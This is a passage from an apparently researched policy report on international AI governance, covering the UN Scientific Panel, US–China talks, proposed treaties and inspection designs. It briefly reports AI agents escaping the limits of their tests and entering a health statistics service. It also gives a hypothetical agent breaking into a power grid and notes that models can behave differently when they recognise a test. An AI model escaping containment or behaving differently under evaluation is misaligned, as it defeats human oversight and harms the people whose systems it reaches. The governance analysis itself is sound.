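**Political selection.** Three UN bodies reviewed about 2,600 candidates, and the United States complained about how the UN chose among them, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about the Russian member because of alleged links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Ties to companies are also a concern. The Council on Foreign Relations counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed,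 2026) reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

The better criticism of the Panel concerns its rules, not its membership. Any panel with members from all over the world will include some whom somebody distrusts, and one without people from industry would know less about AI. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the report leaves open how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Ressa told the Assembly that members keep their disclosures current and strictly limit who can see drafts or attend meetings, but this reassures only people who already trust the Panel. The resolution requires disclosure but does not say that the public may read what is disclosed, and it does not explain how the Panel should set its own rules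 of procedure. In February Britain asked the members to agree on such procedures and publish them, which would take little effort and answer much of the criticism.

**Responsibility for AI.** Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, so that no one seems responsible for the harm. The criticism is right about the definition but fits the report as a whole less well, because the Panel traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment and pointed out that private firms make many of the decisions on training data, safeguards and release.

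The European Union pointed out in June that annual reports are slow for a technology that changes by the month, and asked about faster assessments. The Panel's prompt brief on the OpenAI incident largely resolved this concern for sudden events. The Panel also saves time because its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Speed matters less for long-term change, where the problem is a shortage of studies to summarise.

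The Panel's lack of access to unreleased models is the most damaging limit on what it can know. The main model in the 2026 incident, for example, was internal, so outsiders could not have examined it beforehand. Some methods for detecting deception also require access to a model's internal workings, which developers of closed models seldom give. A panel that sees only published results will tend to describe the AI of several months ago, and will learn of a dangerous internal system only if its owner or an investigator discloses it.

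The United States called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate anything, so the second complaint is about what might follow from its work. The complaint has some basis, because an agreed account of the facts does influence later rules. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly and cannot close the Panel alone. But most of the leading developers are American, and their government is best placed to make them share data, so its opposition may hurt the Panel most by limiting its access to that data.

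### What it would take to assess long-term change

The Panel could start work on scenarios without a new mandate. The IPCC assesses climate modelling by outside research groups, many of which use a common set of pathways for population, growth and emissions so that their results are comparable. The UN Panel could likewise identify a few paths for AI, including one on which progress stops, and invite economists and political scientists to model each to 2050. Their published results would count as "existing research", which the Panel may synthesise. It could report them in a thematic brief, though none of the topics it has announced so far, such as child safety, the environment and financial markets, is about long-term social change.

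Data from developers are harder to get. Besides figures on hiring and pay, researchers would need yearly records of which tasks people hand over to AI and how often they check the results. No developer currently publishes even user numbers that can be compared across companies, and the industry has no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. The first years matter most, because nobody can later record how people worked before AI agents were common.

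Companies would have reason to refuse to send data directly to the Panel, since some of its members work for their competitors. National statistical offices could collect the figures under their existing confidentiality rules and give the Panel only totals. Independent testers could do the same job for unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic, provided that companies did not redact the most important findings. Poorer countries would need money for their own surveys, or the long-term record would repeat the present bias towards rich countries.

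The Panel would also need more staff and a longer time horizon. Its members have other jobs, and many attended two or three meetings a week as the deadline approached. The July report credits three people with editing and drafting support. Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. The Panel also may not last long enough to finish a study that takes several years. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates that review to September 2027, seventeen months before the first members' terms end.

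## What states have agreed so far

The General Assembly resolution that created the Scientific Panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Governments have agreed on much less than this interest might suggest, and hardly any of it is binding.

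| Forum | Who belongs | What it can decide | Main product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members; companies, academics and civil society also take part | Nothing binding | A summary by the two co-chairs, September 2026 |
| AI summits | Countries and companies that the host invites | Declarations that each government may sign or refuse | A declaration at each summit and a set of company promises |
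| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Binding measures against a threat to the peace | A briefing on frontier AI, September 2026 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Whatever both accept | An agreement to talk and to warn each other |
| Pax Silica | The United States and its chosen partners | Joint policy on supply chains | A declaration by ten countries, November 2026 |

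### The Global Dialogue and the summits

The Dialogue began in September 2025 with months of consultations and held its first full session, a two-day meeting in Geneva, in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The summary is the co-chairs' own account of the meeting. It creates no new commitments for the governments that attended and does not show that they agreed with what was said. The second session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, should be harder. Its co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The broad membership that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes agreement difficult.

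Protecting children was one of the most common themes. It is a sensible place to start because the problem is serious and nearly every government can agree on it. But it is little guide to how the Dialogue would handle a subject on which the United States and China, or rich and poor countries, want different things.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These company promises are still the most concrete result of the summits. About 60 countries signed the declaration in Paris in February 2025, but the United States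 and Britain refused. More than 80, including the United States, signed the one in New Delhi a year later, which relied on voluntary projects and contained no firm commitments.

The number of signatories roughly tripled while the subject shifted from the dangers of AI to its benefits. Hosts wanted to include more developing countries, whose governments had good reason to care more about gaining access to AI than about restraining it. The focus on benefits also made the text easier to sign.

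### Whether the 118 countries have a say

The UN advisory body's 2024 report found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, were party to none of the seven non-UN AI initiatives it considered. These included the OECD and G20 principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention. Much of the case for a universal forum stems from this finding.

Several of the seven initiatives were one-off declarations, so counting their participants again today would give much the same result. Including newer initiatives would show wider participation. More countries signed in New Delhi than the 75 that had joined at least one of the original seven, and all 193 UN members can take part in the Global Dialogue.

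The 118 states have therefore gained a place in the discussion but little influence over rules, because the forums they can now join do not make rules.

### The Security Council takes up loss of control

On 23 September 2026, France held a briefing on frontier AI as president of the Security Council, chaired by its foreign minister. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including a possible loss of human control. It came a few days after the Scientific Panel's brief on the OpenAI agents. Members state their positions at a briefing but do not adopt measures.

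France argued that AI falls within the Security Council's remit because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, makes that legal argument stronger than it may seem. The United States and China might both accept a similar resolution on criminal misuse of AI, since most of the new duties would fall on other states. But either could veto a resolution on loss of control, which would most likely begin with a developer in one of those two countries.

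### The US–China channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also show the United States how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, which gives both sides a self-interested reason to continue the talks.

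China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Trade negotiators meet often, so the arrangement was quick to set up. But it may also expose the AI talks to tariff disputes, and the two countries' leaders extended their trade truce by only two months that month.

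Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day both governments announced one in separate statements. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

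The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports its claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials still say "AI". The American term also covers today's systems, so the name does not mean the two countries have begun negotiating about machines far more capable than people.

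#### When would either side use it?

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese electricity network. A quick call from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. But the call would also reveal that an American developer had lost control of a system, and some of what the system could do. If the two sides set a low threshold for reporting, each would have to disclose a lot to a rival. If they set a high threshold, the channel might go unused for years, and officials would have no practice with it when a crisis came.

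Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Such gaps are not unusual in a new arrangement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other of unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation, a delay that would be very long in AI.

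The Cold War comparison is also incomplete because governments controlled the nuclear weapons, while private companies run the AI systems and will usually be the first to know that something has gone wrong. An alert therefore depends on the company noticing the incident and promptly telling its own government. The OpenAI model entered Australia's health statistics service in June 2026, but Australia's prime minister did not disclose this until 23 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If reports between allies can take that long to become public, a channel between rivals will probably need a law requiring developers to report incidents to their own governments first.

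#### What happened in November

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had said the dialogue would meet by November. Whether it met by then depends on how a meeting is defined.

On 10 November, two members of Trump's cabinet gave different impressions of the AI talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The report adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce,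 according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". The account mentions no new safety mechanism. Neither government had reported a separate session of the dialogue by the end of November, so the planned round seems to have consisted of the leaders' conversation and whatever their officials discussed in private.

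Bessent did announce one result the following day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of it. In the first, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The second version is much weaker because it would allow an officer to launch a swarm of drones that then chose its own targets, which the first would forbid.

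Neither version of the Chinese account mentions this commitment. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower, but it appeared in both governments' accounts. For now, the 2026 commitment is best treated as an American description of a conversation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

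The talks have not slowed the rivalry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The incident channel is still worth having, even if it leads to nothing larger, because it addresses a danger that neither country can manage alone. It doesn't require either country to slow down, which is probably why both could accept it.

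### Coalitions and China's own organisation

According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI governance was moving on three levels in September, including coalitions of like-minded states. The United States leads two such coalitions.

The Kyoto Vision, which the United States and 16 other countries had endorsed by early October, aims to use AI to speed up science. It would widen researchers' access to advanced computing and try new ways of funding their work. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists Germany and Japan among the supporters, but also Indonesia, Chile and Kazakhstan.

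Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is about security. Its San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 treats protecting AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), a Russian state media report based on the State Department's announcement. They intend to protect materials, software and know-how, as well as the ports, power supplies and communications that AI depends on. The ten governments can act on these practical matters without waiting for the UN, and the State Department plans joint working groups.

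Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit in South Korea. It was to be open to any willing state, help developing countries build their own AI, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. The proposal did not include inspections or limits on dangerous systems. Such a body could attract many countries that feel left out of American coalitions. But common standards would do little to restrain the leading developers unless the United States took part, which the American position makes unlikely.

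### Who should decide

At the Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen, opposing any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that AI's harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States still cooperates, and has signed several agreements with partners it chose, but it rejects a forum in which other governments could outvote it on a technology that its companies lead.

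China's foreign ministry said it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), and China sees its talks with Washington as compatible with this. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to "closed, exclusive" circles (Jiemian, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). The position is popular with developing countries and constrains China little, because no UN body can inspect a Chinese laboratory without China's consent. China's support for the UN would be seriously tested only if the UN proposed restrictions on Chinese developers.

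Many developing countries ask first for access to AI and an equal vote on how the world governs it. These are separate demands that different forums can meet. The UN can offer a vote but has hardly any computing power to distribute. The United States and China can offer computing power, training and models without offering a vote. A finance minister with a small budget might reasonably take the computing power. If enough governments did so, the bloc that has pressed for universal institutions would weaken, and its members would depend more on suppliers who could later withdraw their help.

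### Which futures states have debated

Loss of control over AI has received the most attention. The Bletchley signatories recognised in 2023 that this could happen, the Security Council discussed it in 2026, and both Xi and American officials say that people must stay in charge. They agree on the principle, but no forum has settled what a developer would have to do, or stop doing, to follow it.

States have discussed the widening of gaps between countries mainly as a problem of access, where schools, clinics and researchers cannot get good AI. This leaves out a more severe risk, that robots will remove the advantage of countries with low wages and that tax revenue will move abroad. The IMF's planning exercise examined that risk in more depth than any of these forums did.

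States have not discussed the remaining scenarios to the same extent. It is mainly researchers who have studied a collapse in wages after full automation, a coup by a few people with obedient AI, and gradual disempowerment, though officials have done some planning for the economic part. A coup is an awkward subject for diplomats because their own governments might carry one out. Gradual disempowerment involves no single incident that they could put on an agenda. The pace of AI research is closer to becoming a diplomatic subject, since people in the industry have called for a slowdown, but no agreement so far would slow it.

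### Is this a regime complex?

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue, with none in overall charge. The political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in a 2004 study of plant genetic resources, where agreements on farming, trade and the environment set different rules on who controlled seeds and genes.

AI governance fits the definition only loosely, and "overlapping conversations" would be a more accurate description for now. The seed agreements contained binding rules that could conflict, whereas the AI forums, which overlap in membership and subject, have mostly produced statements. A country can sign any number of those without having to choose between them. The measures with the most force, such as American chip controls, come from national governments and face no competing international rule.

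The overlap between forums has helped. The United States and China could arrange an incident channel without settling their argument about global governance because they had places to talk outside the UN. If the UN had been the only place to discuss AI, American opposition could have prevented any agreement between them. Countries can also try an idea in a small group before asking everyone to adopt it. Japan and South Korea can work in American coalitions while taking part in the UN's Dialogue.

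Splitting AI talks across many forums mainly hurts smaller countries. A large foreign ministry can send specialists to Geneva, New York, the summits and the standards bodies, while a small one may have a single official for all of them. Powerful states can also take each issue to the forum where they expect the best result. The United States prefers bilateral talks and coalitions, where it chooses its partners, and China praises the UN, where it has more supporters.

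Overlapping forums seem better than the likely alternative, a single forum that the United States ignores. The more pressing problem is that nothing connects them. If the United States warned China about an escaped AI agent, no current agreement would require either government to tell Australia, India or the UN, even if the agent were already in Australian or Indian systems. The two governments could fix this without creating a new institution by agreeing in advance which alerts they would pass on and how soon.

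## Proposed agencies and treaties

No forum where states now discuss AI can send inspectors into a laboratory. Researchers have proposed dozens of new bodies to fill this gap, and four designs illustrate the main choices.

| Design | Who joins | What the body checks | What happens to a violator | Scenario it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Any state, but above all those with chips and large data centres | Training runs, data centres and national regulators | It can no longer import advanced chips | Secret or careless training that leads to misuse or a loss of control |
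| Certification of countries | Any state; a small group can start | Whether a country's AI laws meet a common standard and work in practice | Members refuse its AI products and stop selling it chips | A race to the bottom on safety |
| Joint laboratory | Every party to a treaty, or only the United States and its allies | That nobody else trains systems above a set limit | Sanctions, which the proposals leave vague | A race between companies or states |
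| Framework convention | Ideally every state, with smaller groups for some protocols | Whatever each protocol specifies | Each protocol decides | Several, including loss of control and concentrated power |

The first three designs control how developers build powerful AI. They would do little about gradual disempowerment or a collapse in wages, because systems that pass every safety test could still cause either.

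### An inspection agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) starts with national rules. A company planning to train a frontier model would tell its government beforehand, show how it protects the model from theft, report on its largest data centres and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would then check that each government's system works. The agency could grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, starting with tests of models and trying out inspections only in the fifth and last phase. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and access.

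The penalty would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state without an approved system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. That is a serious threat to most countries, which make no such chips. It would hardly affect the United States, whose companies design them, and China has less to lose because American controls already keep many of them out. To attract China, the agreement would probably have to reward it by restoring access to chips that Washington now withholds, but the US Commerce Department did the opposite in November 2026.

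### Certifying countries

Inspectors might also steal secrets. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that states with less advanced industries are believed to have used the IAEA in this way. Under their design, national regulators would oversee companies, and an International AI Organization would certify each country after checking whether its laws contain the agreed standards and whether its regulators can enforce them. In the version they sketch, countries would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic), companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A country too poor to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.

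Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Few governments want their airlines to lose access to the American market.

Members of the AI organisation would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and would stop selling chips to that country. Governments tend to leave punishment to one another, because punishing a violator usually means losing some trade. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making these trade limits a condition of certification, so that a government that failed to impose them would lose its own certificate. They acknowledge that the rule could backfire, because the departure of one large market might lead others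 to leave.

The larger problem is that customs officers can't see which AI model helped to design a car, whereas an airport can turn away an aircraft. So many products now involve AI that a full import ban would amount to a trade embargo, and hardly any government would impose one on the United States or China over a weak regulator. A ban limited to AI services and chips is more plausible, but even that would depend on the policy of a few governments. In January 2025, as Chesterman recounts, the Biden administration restricted exports of some advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule.

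Certification has a practical advantage over the other designs because a few like-minded countries could begin without a treaty and admit others later. It would work best against companies that move to wherever the rules are weakest, but it would not cover military AI.

### A joint laboratory

A joint laboratory would end the race by leaving only one competitor. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an international laboratory the sole right to train systems above the limit for licensed companies. A political council would authorise each such system, on the recommendation of a separate agency, if the likely benefits to the world justified it.

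Belfield describes a narrower project for the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. The argument for pooling resources is partly about cost. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a single training run could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

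A joint AI laboratory would need inspectors to check that nobody was training a rival system elsewhere, so it would add to an inspection agency's work rather than replace the agency. Supporters often compare such a project to CERN, which does not have to stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator. A joint laboratory would also put the most valuable models in one place. In 2024, according to Belfield, no AI company had good enough security to reliably stop criminal gangs or its own disloyal staff, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

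Belfield thinks an allied project would be less adversarial than a national one or a contest between technology companies. That is probably true among the allies, but China would see the project as the American lead with more money behind it. A fully international project would avoid this problem, but it would require the United States to give up its lead, and an American president seems unlikely to agree to that unless the alternative looked frightening.

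### A framework convention

A framework convention lets states settle goals and procedures while they still disagree about duties. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols that states could negotiate and sign separately, on subjects including access to AI, public safety, concentration of power, manipulation and military use. They propose starting with safety, where a core group of states could adopt the rules before everyone else joined.

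Their safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- negligible risk, with no common rules;
- manageable risk, with national licences that follow common standards;
- tolerable risk, which only the joint laboratory may take;
- unacceptable risk, which nobody may take until adequate safeguards exist.

Biology offers a precedent. In 1975, scientists agreed that riskier gene-splicing experiments needed stronger containment, and they essentially ruled out experiments that no laboratory could be sure of containing.

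Deciding where each tier begins is the difficult part. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear plants, where the chance of severe damage to the reactor core typically has to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. That standard would be much too lax for AI, because even a terrible reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed. If ten developers each ran a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of a global catastrophe for fifty years, the chance of at least one would be almost 5%.

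The paper applies the tiers to two futures. If AI advances slowly and safety research succeeds, national licences cover nearly everything and the laboratory has little to do. If AI advances quickly and nobody can reliably control it, many of the most advanced systems move into the laboratory, and even the laboratory does not train the most powerful ones. One treaty could cover both futures if someone recognises in time which one is happening.

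The usual danger with a framework convention is that states sign the general part and never agree on the rest. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Maas and Villalobos would reduce this danger by naming the planned protocols in the convention itself, with a timetable for negotiating each. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid with a wide scope and specific duties wherever states already agree. For now, those duties might cover protecting children and warning about dangerous incidents, but probably not limits on training.

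The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI. Negotiating it took about two years, and states outside Europe may join, according to GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). But as Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out, each country can decide how to apply it to the private sector, which develops nearly all frontier models. A government can therefore join without requiring its leading laboratories to change anything.

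In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety at the General Assembly, Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards.

### An agency now or later

In September 2024, the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI declined to recommend a new global AI agency. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gives mostly practical reasons. In the body's consultations, nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. The advisers concentrated on near-term risks and on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

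They did not rule out an agency later, and named three developments that might justify one:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- systems in use that nobody can trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of superintelligence.

They also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge.

Two of these developments now look uncomfortably close to happening. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of their tests, and at first Hugging Face did not know whose they were. People stopped the agents and traced them, so arguably neither condition has been met, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether it has. The advisory body suggested that experts keep watch, but did not say who would declare that a threshold had been crossed or what would have to follow.

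A second group asked for more. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents, convened a panel on AGI chaired by Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. The panel defined AGI as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks, and thought it could emerge within the decade, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). It wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider:

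- a global observatory to track progress and warn governments early;
- a system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI;
- a UN framework convention on AGI;
- a feasibility study for a UN agency on AGI.

The two groups disagreed less about the agency than their tone suggests, since the AGI panel asked only for a study. Glenn (2026) explains in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the former presidents, that managing AGI would be far more complex than managing nuclear systems. The investor Jaan Tallinn was a member of both groups. José Jaime Villalobos, a member of the AGI panel, had helped write both the certification proposal and the case for a hybrid convention, so the panel's support for those designs is not independent.

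Former presidents of the Assembly have experience and contacts but cannot add items to its agenda. In May 2026, a year after the panel reported, Glenn's slides still listed a request for the special session as a subject for discussion.

### When restraint pays

A treaty needs more than signatures because each state may do better by breaking it. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing ahead with powerful AI. The first number in each cell is the first state's payoff, and higher numbers are better.

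| | Second state restrains | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First state races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to a mutual race (2 each). But by racing, a state gets 4 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do.

Now add inspectors. Let *d* be the chance that they catch a state that races and *F* the penalty it then suffers. Against a restrained rival, racing is worth 4 − *dF* on average, and restraint is worth 3. Against a racing rival the comparison is between 2 − *dF* and 1. In both cases restraint is better when

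*d* × *F* > 1

The penalty has to exceed about 1.1 if inspectors catch 90% of violations, 2 if they catch half, and 5 if they catch a fifth. A penalty of 5 is more than anything in the table is worth. Poor inspection therefore requires punishments that nobody is likely to impose on a great power.

False accusations raise the required penalty further. If inspectors wrongly accuse a restrained state with probability *e*, restraint also carries a risk of punishment, and the condition becomes (*d* − *e*) × *F* > 1. With a 60% chance of catching a violator and a 10% chance of a false accusation, the penalty has to exceed 2, up from about 1.7 without false accusations.

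In practice, the main penalty for the United States or China would be that the other started racing too. That would cut the violator's payoff from 4 to 2, so the chance of detection would have to be above 50% to deter cheating. This penalty works only while the other side is still restrained. If both are already racing, neither can threaten to start, and neither has a reason to stop first.

The speed of detection also matters. Over ten years of mutual restraint, a state collects 30. A state that races from the start, goes unnoticed for *t* years and then faces a racing rival collects 4*t* + 2(10 − *t*), which is more than 30 only if *t* is above 5. This is reassuring if a lead grows slowly, but if AI research can speed itself up, a single year of racing alone might be worth far more than 4. If it were worth 10, *d* × *F* would have to exceed 7 to deter a state from breaking away first.

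The payoffs can also change in the treaty's favour. Suppose both governments come to believe that a hasty developer could lose control of its own system, so that racing alone is worth only 2.5. Each state then does best to show restraint if the other does, even without a penalty for racing. It still races if it expects the other to, so the inspectors' main job would be to reassure each state that the other is complying. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore improve compliance more than harsher sanctions would. However, no one has measured these payoffs in a real negotiation, and a government made up of rival ministries and companies may not behave like a single player.

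### What inspectors could detect

Hardware is the first thing to look for, because the largest training runs need enormous buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that very few companies can make. Belfield compares this with nuclear trade, where each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three.

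Governments could give every advanced chip an identity number, record each sale and send auditors to check random samples. The arithmetic of sampling is encouraging. If an owner has secretly diverted a share *f* of its chips, the chance that an audit of *n* random chips finds at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of an owner's registered chips are missing, an audit of 300 chips has a 95% chance of detecting the loss, whether the owner has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If only 0.1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and auditors would need to check about 3,000 chips to bring it back to 95%. This works only if the auditors choose the sample themselves and the register is complete, because the audit cannot detect the loss of chips that were never registered.

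Auditors could also check how owners use their chips. Belfield describes a scheme by Yonadav Shavit in which auditors would send cryptographic puzzles to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation, which protects commercial secrets. Some companies and governments that would never let a foreign inspector read their code might accept this.

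Tracking chips and buildings, however, does not detect a better algorithm or a copy of a stolen model. Belfield concedes that the approach becomes much less convincing if algorithms improve a great deal, or if developers learn to spread training over many small sites. A fixed limit on computing power also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, the same limit would allow the equivalent of 32 times as much training after five years.

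Counting chips would not have prevented the 2026 incident either. OpenAI trained the models openly as a known developer, and the problem was how they behaved in tests. Inspectors would have needed access to unreleased models and to the company's security arrangements, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. The chance of detection in the compliance game is therefore high for a secret gigawatt data centre and low for most other violations. A first treaty would do well to set limits on things that inspectors can detect.

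### Writing a treaty for an uncertain future

Any compute threshold written into an AI treaty will become outdated. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example, but by Belfield's figures OpenAI had already used 20 times that for GPT-4. A year later regulators were converging on 10²⁶, and Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 200,000 times the first threshold, will be possible by 2030.

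Negotiators can keep numerical thresholds out of the main text of an AI treaty. The treaty would state its purpose and tiers, and a technical committee would set and revise the thresholds in an annex. The Montreal Protocol works partly this way. A two-thirds vote of its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its lists, and the change binds every party without new ratification. Great powers may not accept being outvoted on AI. A compromise would let the committee update technical measurements by itself and leave any new restriction to governments.

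A trigger imposes a duty once AI is found to have a specified capability. For example, a treaty might require all parties to stop training larger models within thirty days if two independent laboratories find that a model can copy itself to outside computers without help, unless two-thirds of the parties vote against stopping. The voting clause matters most because it makes action the default. A government that wants delay has to find votes for it, whereas in most international bodies the government that wants action has to find them. A trigger of this kind also eases the evidence dilemma, because states decide what to do before the evidence arrives.

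Triggers can be evaded, and they depend on rough measurements. Developers will try to stay just below the threshold, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and if task length doubles every four months, an error of that size would set off a trigger almost five months too early or too late. Using several tests, run by laboratories that no developer pays, would reduce both problems but not remove them.

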